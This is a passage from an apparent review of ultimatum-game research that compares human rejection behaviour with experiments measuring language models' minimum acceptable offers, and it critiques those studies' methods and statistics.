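Experimenters can also keep a human proposer and change what else that person could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that responders refused the same offer at different rates depending on the proposer's other options. A model based only on final payoffs cannot explain this, because the payoffs from accepting the offer and from refusing it stay the same whatever the other options are. Falk and colleagues conclude that such models cannot fully capture how people punish unkindness.

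A later online experiment at the University of Hamburg shows how large the effect can be. The 427 responders decided whether to accept a split that gave the proposer 8 units and them 2, in a series of games with different alternatives:

| What else the proposer could have chosen | Responders who refused the 8:2 split |
|---|---|
| An equal split | 57% |
| A split that put the proposer behind | 48–49% |
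| Nothing else | 36% |
| Only something worse for the responder | 32% |

Over a third of responders rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice. An unkind intention can't explain those rejections, but spite or a dislike of getting less than the proposer can. The rejection rate was about 22 percentage points higher when the proposer could have offered an equal split, which is evidence that intentions also matter. The stakes were small because the experimenters paid only 43 of the 427 responders, and everyone answered by the strategy method, so the differences between games are probably more reliable than the exact rates.

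To test an AI, the researcher would list both of the proposer's options in the prompt and state which one the proposer chose. A Fehr–Schmidt responder would give the same answer to the 8:2 split whatever the other option was, while a responder that punishes intentions would reject it more often if the proposer could have offered an equal split instead.

A prompt that mentions an equal split may remind the model of a fairness norm, and that reminder alone could lead it to reject the offer. A control prompt could mention the equal split but explain that the rules prevented the proposer from choosing it. If the model rejects just as often in the control, the reminder is probably responsible. If it rejects only when the proposer could have offered the equal split, it is taking the proposer's choice into account.

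### When refusing does not hurt the proposer

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share. If the split is $8 and $2, the responder ends up $6 behind the proposer by accepting and $8 behind by refusing. For a Fehr–Schmidt responder with envy parameter α = 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and refusing is worth −0.5 × 8 = −4. In general, accepting an offer s is better by s(1 + α), so this type of responder accepts every positive offer, however strong its envy. Spite and a wish to punish also give no reason to refuse, because the proposer loses nothing.

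Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* that 30–40% of responders still rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version of this game, where the proposer never learned of the rejection, so these responders were not trying to send the proposer a message. Yamagishi and colleagues think that anger or moral disgust leads people to ignore the immediate consequences. They think these emotions commit people to behaving consistently, which protects their integrity and, over time, their reputation.

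Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found far fewer refusals. They point out that earlier experiments had used prearranged offers or had shown responders only unfair ones, so participants might have doubted that the proposer was real. In their experiment, people played both games against each other, and each proposer chose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing which game it was, so unfair offers were equally common in both.

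Responders refused the 80:20 split 33.3% of the time in the ultimatum game and 6.5% of the time in the impunity game, yet they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game. Frowning, measured by sensors on some responders' faces, didn't predict refusal. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse mainly to affect the proposer's payoff, and that anger alone is not enough to make them refuse.

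The newer experiment controls offers and expectations better, so its comparison between the two games deserves more weight. It doesn't rule out the motive that Yamagishi and colleagues describe, since some refusals remained. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also found private refusal rates significantly above zero, and higher rates when refusals were public. Some people do seem unwilling to accept poor treatment, but how common this is depends heavily on the experiment.

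A researcher could run the impunity game on a language model by changing one line of the rules, so that the proposer keeps their share after a refusal. If the model stops refusing, it was refusing to affect the proposer's payoff. If it continues, it may be unwilling to accept poor treatment, or it may have overlooked the change because the rest of the prompt looks like the familiar ultimatum game. Asking the model to state what both players would receive if it accepted and if it refused would help distinguish these two explanations.

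Another version would let the model send the proposer a complaint while accepting the money. Human responders refuse unfair offers significantly less often when they can express their feelings to the proposer. If the model also complained instead of refusing, its earlier refusals were probably a way of objecting to the offer.

*Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) describes a middle case between full punishment and none, in which a rejection destroys only part of each player's share. If it destroys 80%, rejecting a $9:$1 split leaves the proposer with $1.80 and the responder with $0.20. Proposers offered much more when a rejection would destroy more. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, though, the responder's threshold stays the same, because a rejection shrinks the payoff and the gap in equal proportion. An AI responder whose threshold changed with the share destroyed would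 not fit the Fehr–Schmidt model.

### An estimate of α for a language model

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated α for Gemma-7B, a small language model from Google. The sums ranged from 2 to 10 units, and the proposer divided them in whole units. They ran each set-up 100 times and calculated α from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half of the time.

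Gemma's switching point was close to 1 unit, so it accepted practically any positive offer. Corazzini and colleagues nevertheless report an α of about 0.454. They compare this with typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0, which correspond to rejection thresholds of 27–33%, and conclude that the model has a weak but persistent aversion to getting less than the other player.

The α estimate of 0.454 does not fit Gemma's behaviour. It implies a threshold of 24%, so Gemma should have refused both 1 and 2 units out of 10. Accepting 1 out of 10 means that α can be no higher than 0.125, and it could be zero, because a payoff-maximising responder would also accept.

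The range of sums may be part of the problem. Accepting one unit from a sum of 3 is compatible with any α up to 1, and accepting one unit from a sum of 4 is compatible with any α up to 0.5. An average of such limits could be well above 0.125, but it would mostly reflect how coarsely the experiment divided the small sums. Offers in smaller steps would give a better estimate of α.

Corazzini and colleagues also estimate β at 0.542 from Gemma's offers as proposer, and conclude that the model dislikes being ahead more than being behind. But a proposer in an ultimatum game may make generous offers only to avoid rejection, so offers in a dictator game would have been better evidence.

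Prompts that gave the players a gender raised the switching point slightly, to about 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. Neither figure suggests much willingness to refuse. The experiment also didn't vary the proposer's intentions or alternatives, or whether a refusal hurt the proposer, so even a much higher switching point would not have shown that Gemma disliked getting less than the proposer.

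### Punishment by an unharmed observer

Other researchers have found language models very willing to punish unfairness when they are not its victims. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a third-party punishment game, in which an observer watches one player divide 30 points with another. The split is either equal or favours the first player, by up to 20:10. The observer has 10 points and can give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's payoff to zero, which leaves the second player's payoff unchanged.

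Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran 1,017 copies of each model, each with a persona prompt based on one participant. Every person and copy made 60 decisions, covering all combinations of split and cost. The instructions described each pair of players as new and unrelated.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment instead jumped between an equal split and 16:14, then stayed high. The models generally responded less to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people in how they responded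 to cost.

Participants also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. More negative ratings went with more punishment, and asking for ratings increased punishment in both people and models. Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the models use something like emotions in their decisions. But asking a model about feelings also adds emotional language to the text it is continuing, which could make punishment a more likely continuation without any intermediate state resembling an emotion.

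We can learn little about costly rejection from these results. Nobody has treated the observer unfairly, so punishing a 16:14 split cannot be a refusal to be treated poorly. A dislike of being behind also explains the pattern badly. The observer has 10 points, so it is 5 points behind the first player after an equal split and 6 points behind after a 16:14 split. That one-point difference can hardly account for a sudden jump in punishment. A rule that people should divide money equally would explain the jump much better.

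In the ultimatum game, the more unfair an offer is, the less the responder loses by rejecting it. Liu and colleagues instead varied unfairness and cost separately, which makes it easier to see how a participant weighs them. But each point was worth only 0.01 yuan to the human participants, and the models could not spend their points.

A researcher could connect the two games by having the same model see a 16:14 split as an observer and receive an offer of 14 points out of 30 as a responder. Refusing the 14 points would require an α above 7, far beyond the usual human estimates. If the model punished the split as an observer but accepted 14 points as a responder, its punishment would be evidence that it enforces a norm between other people, but not that it gives up its own payoff when it is treated unfairly.

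## Measuring the lowest offer an AI accepts

Researchers can look for a language model's threshold by asking for it directly, asking about every possible offer, presenting a single unfair offer, or reading the probabilities the model gives to accepting and refusing. These procedures can give different results for the same model, partly because some assume that a threshold exists.

### Asking for a minimum

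The quickest procedure is to ask the model what it would accept:

> Another player will divide $100 between the two of you. State the smallest amount you will accept. The other player will not see your answer before making an offer. If the offer is lower than your number, neither of you receives anything. Reply with a whole number only.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, a shorter question of this kind in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. A single reply gives the threshold to the nearest dollar, so the method suits experiments with many conditions. The sentence saying that the other player won't see the answer matters because, without it, the model could state a high minimum as a bargaining move.

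Asking a model for the lowest offer it would accept forces it to give a single number, which can't describe a model that would refuse $10, accept $40 and refuse $70. The stated minimum may also differ from what the model does with an actual offer. For example, it might answer "$30" because accounts of the game often mention that figure, and then accept $10. A researcher can check for this by starting new conversations and offering amounts just above and just below the stated minimum.

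### Asking about every offer

In a sweep, the researcher presents one offer at a time:

> Another player has $10 to divide and offers you $3, keeping $7. If you accept, you both receive those amounts. If you refuse, neither of you receives anything. You will not play again, and nobody else will learn what you chose. Answer "accept" or "refuse".

Researchers run the prompt several times for each offer from $0 to $10. If the model rejects every offer up to $3 and accepts every offer from $4 up, its threshold is $4. When the answers vary, researchers need a rule for setting the threshold. For Gemma, Corazzini and colleagues used the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half of the time.

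A sweep can reveal behaviour that a stated minimum hides, including refusals of generous offers and refusal rates that do not fall as offers rise. Chen and Schonger note in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that in many experiments, some people switch between accepting and refusing more than once.

Each offer should go into a new conversation. If one prompt lists all eleven offers, the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, and it may produce a clean threshold just by staying consistent.

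### Presenting one unfair offer

Some experiments use only one offer, often an 80:20 split:

> Another player had $10 to divide. They keep $8 and offer you $2. If you refuse, neither of you receives anything. Do you accept?

Offering only $2 gives a refusal rate for that amount but doesn't show the lowest offer a model would accept. A model that refuses $2 might accept $3, accept only $5 or more, or refuse every offer, while one that accepts it might refuse anything lower or accept any amount.

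Testing a single offer is more useful for comparing situations, such as a split chosen by a person and one chosen by a lottery. But if the model always accepts $2 in the ordinary game, no other situation can make it accept more often. A researcher who runs a sweep first can choose an offer near the threshold, where the refusal rate can rise or fall.

### Reading the probabilities

Since a language model works by predicting the next word, the researcher can end the prompt where the answer belongs:

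> The other player keeps $8 and offers you $2. Your decision, in one word, is to

The researcher then reads the probabilities of "accept" and "refuse" and calculates

P(accept) = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(refuse)]

If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.60 and "refuse" 0.20, the acceptance rate is 0.60 out of 0.80, or 75%, leaving out the 0.20 that belongs to other words. Reading these probabilities once replaces hundreds of repeated runs, and it can show a small change that a few sampled answers would miss. Zhang and colleagues used a related method for numerical answers in the dictator game. They took the ten most likely next tokens, dropped any that were not valid amounts, and averaged the rest, weighted by probability.

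The method works only if the developer makes the probabilities available. It also works poorly for reasoning models, because their answer depends on the steps they write first, and a reading taken straight after the prompt skips those steps. A result of 75% measures how often the model would write "accept", not how strongly it objects to the offer.

### Whether people refuse the offers they say they would

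Asking for a minimum is a form of the strategy method, which experimenters use with people because low offers are rare. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) gives an example from another game, in which only 5 of 66 first movers passed the decision to the second player. If the experimenters had waited for actual decisions, they would have had 5 answers from second players instead of 66.

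Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons between the strategy method and live decisions, where people respond to what the other player has actually done. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. Most of the comparisons used games other than the ultimatum game. In games that allowed punishment, people often punished much less under the strategy method. In one game where punishment was cheap, 42% of players punished a selfish choice after seeing it, but none decided in advance to punish it.

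One of the mixed results comes from an ultimatum experiment by Oxoby and McLeish (2004). Overall acceptance was similar, at 76.7% for live decisions and 81.5% under the strategy method, but low offers produced a large gap:

| Offer out of 10 | Accepted in live decisions | Accepted under the strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 10% | About 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 37% |

Brandts and Charness could not test these differences statistically because the original article lacked the necessary data. In another ultimatum experiment, Armantier (2004) found much more agreement. Responders stated a minimum, saw the offer and could then change their decision, with a 50% chance that the change would count. They changed it only 5.9% of the time, most often when the offer was just below their minimum. But people who have just stated a minimum may be reluctant to go against it.

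Chen and Schonger found the opposite pattern from Oxoby and McLeish. In an online experiment with 78 responders and a sum of 50 cents, acceptance was about 22 percentage points higher in live decisions after adjusting for the size of the offer. In a laboratory experiment with 418 participants and a sum of €1, the gap was 18 points. When they pooled earlier ultimatum experiments, the gap was about 20 points, or 10 when they gave larger experiments more weight. This agrees with the 13-point difference that Oosterbeek and colleagues found between studies.

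The two sets of results may differ because they concern different offers. In the laboratory experiment, more than 80% of offers were 40% or 50% of the sum. Responders accepted every live offer of 40%, but a significant number refused that offer under the strategy method. Oxoby and McLeish found their gap at offers of 10–30%. People may therefore overstate how often they would refuse fairly good offers and understate how often they would refuse very bad ones. This explanation is tentative because no single experiment has shown both effects.

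Even two versions of the strategy method can give different results. In the same laboratory experiment, asking responders for the lowest offer they would accept lowered the acceptance rate by about 4 points compared with asking them about each offer.

Comparisons between situations are probably more reliable than exact thresholds. Brandts and Charness found no case in which an effect appeared under the strategy method but not in live decisions. Chen and Schonger dispute that effects found with the strategy method carry over to live decisions. When they called the players "dictator" and "subject", the gap between the methods grew from 18 to 27 points, but the evidence for this increase was weak.

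Aina et al. (2020) designed a one-shot ultimatum experiment to test whether seeing a greedy offer frustrates people in a way that imagining one does not. Researchers can't assume that a language model becomes frustrated, but its answers may still differ between the two methods because the prompts contain different words, and a list of every possible offer draws attention to the equal split. Researchers can write any offer into a model's prompt without waiting for a proposer to make it, so they can easily use both methods and compare the results.

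### An early sweep with simulated people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) ran one of the first full sweeps of offers in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*. The sweep is now mainly of historical interest because all five models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 generation, which far more capable systems have since replaced.

The prompts described a game between two named people. In one example, Mr. Wagner had $10 and offered Ms. Huang $4. The text stopped just before Ms. Huang's decision, and the researchers read the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject". The prompts covered every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

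To simulate a varied group of participants, the researchers combined each of 500 surnames from five racial and ethnic groups with both "Mr." and "Ms.", which gave 1,000 names. They formed 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder from these names and tested eleven offers with each pair, for 110,000 prompts per model.

Only the most capable model, text-davinci-002, responded to the size of the offer as people do. Its simulated responders almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. Whatever the offer, the two cheapest models nearly always accepted it and the third nearly always rejected it. The fourth accepted $0 about 60% of the time and always accepted $10, but its responses varied little with the offers in between.

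The third model shows why a refusal rate alone can mislead. Its rate was higher than any human group's, but it also turned down offers of the whole $10. Someone who tested it only with $2 would have missed this and might have concluded that it cared intensely about fairness.

Names had a consistent effect on text-davinci-002's decisions across offers, as pairs that were more likely to reach agreement at $1 were also more likely to do so at $4. On average, men accepted $2 from women 60% of the time, while women accepted $2 from men 20% of the time. The payoffs were identical, so the refusals depended heavily on which people the model was simulating.

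Aher and colleagues tested how well models imitate people, so their results are better evidence about imitation than about a model's own willingness to give up a payoff. They also warn that the training data almost certainly described these experiments. They wrote new material for three other classic studies to reduce this problem, but they used the familiar $10 version of the ultimatum game, so the model could have produced a human-like curve by drawing on published results.

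### Generating many different scenarios

In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tried to avoid the textbook game by collecting everyday stories with the same structure. Paid workers wrote some of the stories and text-davinci-002 wrote others. This project also tested models that are now obsolete, but anyone who wants to disguise the game still faces the same difficulties.

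Reviewers accepted only 115 of the model's 400 stories for the dictator and ultimatum games. The most common fault was that the proposer had no authority to make the split. When the researchers checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, they put the rate of wrongly accepted stories at 28%.

The researchers also found it extremely hard to invent a convincing reason why a refusal would destroy the proposer's share. They therefore let the proposer keep it after a refusal, which turned the ultimatum game into an impunity game. In the multiple-choice tests, larger models with extra training to follow instructions rejected stingy offers more often, but this is weak evidence about refusals in the standard game.

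The stories varied in whether the players would meet again. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between the models' answers in the one-shot and repeated versions. Telling a model "you will not play again" may therefore not be enough to make it treat the game as one-shot.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

In a hypothetical example, two models each receive every whole-dollar offer from $1 to $10 many times. One accepts every offer of $4 or more and rejects every lower offer. The other rejects offers at random 30% of the time, whatever the amount.

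| Offer | Refusals, threshold model | Refusals, random model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 to $3 | 100% | 30% |
| $4 to $10 | 0% | 30% |
| Average of all ten offers | 30% | 30% |

The averages are identical, but only the threshold model behaves as if it objects to low offers. It rejects the $1, $2 and $3 offers in each complete sweep, giving up $6 in total. The random model gives up $16.50 on average because it rejects large offers as often as small ones.

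A test with only the $2 offer would find refusal rates of 100% and 30%, and readers might mistake the random model's 30% for a mild preference for fairness. The majority rule would also mislead, because the random model accepts $1 in 70% of runs and would therefore get the same $1 threshold as a payoff-maximising responder.

A single sweep could also make the random model look orderly. In about 5% of sweeps, it would by chance show no reversals, either refusing offers up to some point and accepting all higher ones, or accepting every offer.

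Repeated answers at every offer make it possible to fit a curve:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × offer))

Here b measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer, and a sets the general level of acceptance. The model is equally likely to accept or refuse an offer of −a/b. For the random model, b is 0 and a is about 0.85, so no such offer exists. For the threshold model, the best-fitting curve is almost vertical between $3 and $4. A threshold therefore means little without a measure of how steeply acceptance rises around it.

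### Common sources of error

Models sometimes answer neither "accept" nor "refuse". Suppose a model receives a $2 offer 100 times, accepts 30 times, refuses 10 times, and otherwise writes that an AI has no use for money. If the researcher discards those 60 answers, the refusal rate is 25%. The true rate could be from 10% to 70%, depending on what the model would have chosen if pressed. Aher and colleagues reduced this problem by revising their prompts until nearly all the probability fell on the two valid answers. They did this before looking at the results, so they could not favour a wording that gave the answer they expected. For text-davinci-002, the two valid answers received 99.5% of the probability.

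The wording of the question also matters. "Should the responder accept?" elicits advice, "would a person accept?" elicits a prediction, and "do you accept?" elicits a decision. A model could advise refusing $2, predict that most people would refuse it, and still accept it. In some tests by Chan and colleagues, a model played an assistant advising one of the characters. It often argued for goodwill and a good reputation, although nothing in the prompt stated that the characters would meet again. Such advice is weak evidence of what the model would do as the responder.

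Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words according to its own probabilities. At lower temperatures it favours the likeliest word more strongly, and at 0 it always picks that word. If p is the probability of accepting at a temperature of 1, and the model chooses only between the two answers, the probability at a temperature T above 0 is

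p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

The random model in the example accepts 70% of offers at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5 and all of them at 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 would remove its refusals without changing the model, while the threshold model would behave the same at every temperature. Two experiments that use different temperatures may give different results for the same model.

Running a model 1,000 times is more like asking one person the same question 1,000 times than like asking 1,000 people. The repetitions give a precise estimate of how that model answers that prompt, but they provide no evidence about other models and little about other wordings. Changing the characters' names adds variety without adding independent participants. Aher and colleagues report that the gender difference had a probability below 1 in 10^16 of arising by chance. That figure is so small partly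 because they ran thousands of name pairs, all through a single model with a single wording. Testing several paraphrases of the prompt, with "accept" and "refuse" in both orders, would show whether a result depends on the phrasing.

Finally, a prompt that mentions the "ultimatum game" may lead the model to repeat accounts of how people play from its training data. Removing the name helps, but the game is still easy to recognise from the $10, the proposer and the take-it-or-leave-it offer. A researcher could replace the money with 37 units of an unfamiliar good and check whether the lowest share the model accepts stays the same. If it falls, the model was probably drawing on accounts of the original game. Disguising the game can also change it by accident, as the faulty stories that Chan and colleagues collected show, so the researcher should first check that the model understands the payoffs.

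## What language models accept when given no character to play

Researchers can ask a language model for its threshold without giving it a name, a personality or a background. The model then isn't imitating a particular person, though its answer still depends on its training and the wording of the question. In experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026, average thresholds ranged from almost nothing to nearly half the sum. The results conflict on whether thresholds are higher when a model acts for a person, and on the effect of having a model reason before it answers.

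### Six models and four sums of money

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the lowest share they would accept. The 16 conditions varied the sum ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000), the proposer (a person or another AI), and whether the model played for itself or advised a person. They first ran each condition 100 times, then reduced this to 50 because the answers varied so little. Each run began in a new conversation, and the model had to write a reason before giving its lowest acceptable share as a number between 0 and 1.

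The table shows each model's average threshold and how many percentage points it changed with the sum and the players:

| Model | Average threshold | Sum ten times larger | Human proposer instead of AI | Acting for a person instead of itself | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.23% | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 795 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.98% | +2.7 | −14.9 | −9.8 | 1,400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.79% | −5.8 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 1,400 |
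| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 16.49% | −6.6 | +6.5 | −11.4 | 710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.27% | −4.9 | +12.8 | +29.6 | 597 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.71% | +0.4 | +1.7 | −3.3 | 1,365 |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to a payoff-maximising responder, with a threshold of 0.23%, or about two cents out of $10. Mistral 7B usually accepted nothing less than an equal split, although its answers varied considerably. Rand and colleagues put the average human threshold at roughly 20–35%, so four of the six models would accept offers that many people refuse.

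The experiment did not check these stated minimums against actual offers. The prompts also didn't mention that the game is played once or that the proposer won't see the answer, so a high minimum could be a bargaining move. Models sometimes mentioned tit-for-tat in their reasons, mostly as proposers, though that strategy makes sense only in repeated games.

The answer format may have distorted the lowest thresholds. A model that would accept one cent out of $10 should answer 0.001, the fraction of the sum. If it answered 0.01, the amount in dollars, the experiment would record its threshold as 1% of the sum, which is ten times too high.

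Araujo and Uhlig considered whether the models were copying answers from published experiments. They concluded from the models' written reasons that copying played little or no role, but warned that such reasons don't reliably show how a model reached its decision. A model can also learn a typical answer from the literature without mentioning it, so the reasons are weak evidence that the models weren't repeating a norm they had learned.

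### Larger sums and smaller shares

As the sum grew from $10 to $10,000, the fitted trend for DeepSeek's threshold fell from 23.7% to 3.8% of the sum, and Gemma's fell from 20.4% to 3.1%. In dollars, DeepSeek's threshold rose from $2.37 to about $380 and Gemma's from $2.04 to about $310. Both grew roughly 150-fold, while the sum grew 1,000-fold.

These two models resemble human responders, who also accept smaller shares of larger sums. Neither fits the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which a responder demands the same share of every sum. GPT-5 mini and Mistral do fit it, with thresholds of nearly 0% and nearly 50%. However, a constant threshold could also mean that the language model ignored the sum.

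None of the models could collect the money, so a threshold that falls as the sum grows doesn't prove that refusing cost them more. They may have learned from text about people that refusing 5% of $10,000 sounds foolish.

### Who proposes and who gets the money

A single average does not show the large differences between conditions. The next table gives approximate thresholds for two models, calculated from the regressions that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the answers. It stops at $1,000 because some of the fitted lines fall below zero at $10,000.

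| Proposer | Model acts for | Gemma 3, $10 | Gemma 3, $1,000 | Llama 3.3, $10 | Llama 3.3, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Itself | 19% | 17% | 2% | 36% |
| Person | Itself | 12% | 6% | 7% | 1% |
| AI | A person | 11% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Person | A person | 35% | 6% | 7% | 2% |

Llama 3.3's average threshold rises with the sum, but only because it rises when the model plays for itself against another AI. In the other three conditions, the model would accept almost any offer, especially at higher stakes. A general dislike of unequal splits would not explain why its threshold at $1,000 is more than a third of the sum against an AI but about 1% against a person.

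Gemma's threshold for a $10 game between two people is about 35%, which is typical of humans. At this stake, acting for a person raises its threshold by about 23 points if the proposer is a person and lowers it by 8 points if the proposer is an AI. The average effect of −1.5 points in the first table is therefore a poor estimate of the effect in either case.

Llama 3.2 3B's minimum acceptable offer was half whenever a person was involved. When it played against another AI on its own behalf, its minimum was about 23% of $10 and 4% of $1,000. Its average of 36% combines both cases.

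The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference between the model acting for a person and playing for itself. The prompts asked what share a person "should accept" but what share the model "would accept", so they changed both the beneficiary and whether the model was giving advice or making a decision. The comparison between human and AI proposers doesn't have this problem.

### Missing answers and inconsistent offers

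Araujo and Uhlig kept only complete and consistent answers. They don't report how many they discarded, but 16 conditions with at least 50 runs each should produce at least 800 answers per model. DeepSeek has 710 and Llama 3.2 has 597, so at least 11% and 25% of their answers are missing. The regressions for DeepSeek give no estimate for the interaction between player types, so one of its four combinations of players seems to have no usable answers.

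The missing answers could change the averages noticeably. Suppose 203 of Llama 3.2's 800 answers are missing. If all 203 had been zero, its average threshold would fall from 36% to 27%, and if all had been 50%, it would rise to 40%. DeepSeek's average would fall between 15% and 20% by the same calculation. Neither model's place in the ranking would change, but small differences between conditions could disappear.

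The same six models also played as proposers, and each one's average offer was higher than its average threshold. Llama 3.3 offered 44% and had a threshold of 10%, while Llama 3.2 offered 68% and had a threshold of 36%. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the most generous offers reflect fear of rejection. If so, these models expect other responders to have much higher thresholds than their own.

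DeepSeek made the opposite mistake in one condition. When it advised a person making an offer to an AI, it recommended about 10% at every stake. As an AI responder facing a human proposer, it demanded more than that at every stake, so it would have rejected all of those offers. A player with a settled view of what an AI should accept would not make both choices, so DeepSeek's stated threshold may depend more on the role and wording in the prompt than on a stable preference.

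### Five consumer chatbots

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the design with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five models' thresholds fell significantly as the sum increased. When the models acted for a person, their thresholds rose by 11 to 26 points. Ten repetitions of 16 conditions with five models would give 800 responder answers, but the abstract reports 8,532 without explaining the difference, so it is unclear how many independent runs support these results.

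Gu describes the falling thresholds as consistent with rational behaviour. They do suggest that the models took the sum into account, but a payoff-maximising responder would accept almost any offer, so its threshold would already be near zero and could hardly fall. The models are better described as demanding a fair share when little money is involved and relaxing that demand when refusing would waste more.

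The effect of acting for a person contradicts the earlier experiment, in which five of the six models demanded less on average for a person than for themselves. A likely reason is the difference in models, since Gu used consumer products, while Araujo and Uhlig ran five of their six models on a laptop. Chatbot products may also come with hidden instructions from the developer, such as to look after the user's interests. But the results conflict even between products of one company, since ChatGPT's threshold rose by at least 11 points and GPT-5 mini's stayed close to zero.

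Gu attributes the pattern to what the abstract calls identity internalization. Developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Gu argues that repeated rounds of this training make models behave as if they were human. Loyalty to a user can't explain the pattern, according to Gu, because models are sensitive to the presence of a human even when they are not serving one.

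There are simpler explanations. A model that plays for itself may offer more to a person because it expects people to refuse low offers, as they do. It needs to know about human behavior to do this, but it doesn't have to behave like a human itself. A model acting for a person may demand more because it treats the person as a client, or because the usual negotiation advice is not to settle for too little.

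The threshold result also seems to count against Gu's interpretation. A model that behaved as if it were human should demand as much for itself as for a person, but the five chatbots demanded much less for themselves.

A better experiment would vary the client but keep the question the same. The model would be asked "What should I accept?" by a person in some runs and by another AI in others. If the threshold rose for both clients, the role of adviser would explain the effect. If it rose only for the human client, the model's advice would depend on who receives the money. Neither result would require the model to regard itself as human.

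### Does reasoning lower the threshold?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four developers, some with explicit reasoning and some without. The partner had 100 points to divide, and each model stated its minimum acceptable offer 100 times. They call the results an acceptance rate, but the figures are the stated minimums divided by 100, so a higher figure means the model would refuse more offers.

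| Developer | Without reasoning | Average minimum (standard deviation) | With reasoning | Average minimum (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 10.0 (11.8) | o1 | 6.8 (14.2) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 (3.6) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.6 (8.8) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 (11.5) | DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9 (3.4) |

In the fourth pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also set a higher minimum with extended thinking on. Models in two families set lower minimums with reasoning than without it, and models in the other two set higher ones.

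Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models do less to enforce norms, but their ultimatum results support this only weakly. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 has a P value of 0.083, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the reported averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 0.09 for the Google pair. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is larger and statistically significant. Li and Shirado acknowledge that their results on punishment vary between model families, whereas reasoning reduced cooperation in all four.

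The standard deviations show that an average can misrepresent a model's answers here too. If o1 had answered 50 points in one run out of eight and 1 point in the rest, its average would be about 7 and its standard deviation about 16, close to the reported figures. In that case, o1 would usually accept almost anything and occasionally insist on half. R1's answers varied much less, and most were probably near 20 points. R1 may have reasoned its way to the familiar fact that human responders usually reject offers below 20%, but the numbers alone can't confirm this.

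The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each pair share much of their training, but developers may have changed other things between them. They ran a better test in a public goods game, where they made GPT-4o write out more reasoning steps. It cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it wrote 15 steps first. They didn't vary the number of steps in the ultimatum game, so the effect on thresholds is unknown.

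The prompt said that future interaction was "uncertain", so this was not a strict one-shot game, and a high minimum could be partly strategic.

Results from the other punishment games make the low thresholds harder to interpret. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points, received nothing in return, and could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or 5 for each point paid. Gemini 2.0 Flash paid in all 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 90. Refusing an offer of 10 out of 100 would remove 9 points from the proposer for each point given up, yet both models set an average minimum of about 10 points.

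A responder willing to give up 1 point to remove 5 from the proposer would refuse any offer below about 17. The two situations differ in other ways, since refusing 10 points means giving up more than spending 6, and a partner who gives nothing back may seem worse than a stingy proposer. Even so, a model with a low threshold in the ultimatum game may still give up points to punish elsewhere.

GPT-4o paid to punish in only 13 of the 100 trials in which it had lost points itself. When a player took points from someone else instead, it paid the same price in 98 trials. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models readily punish unfairness between other players. Not all models show this gap, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 punished in nearly all trials of both games.

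### Models released in 2026

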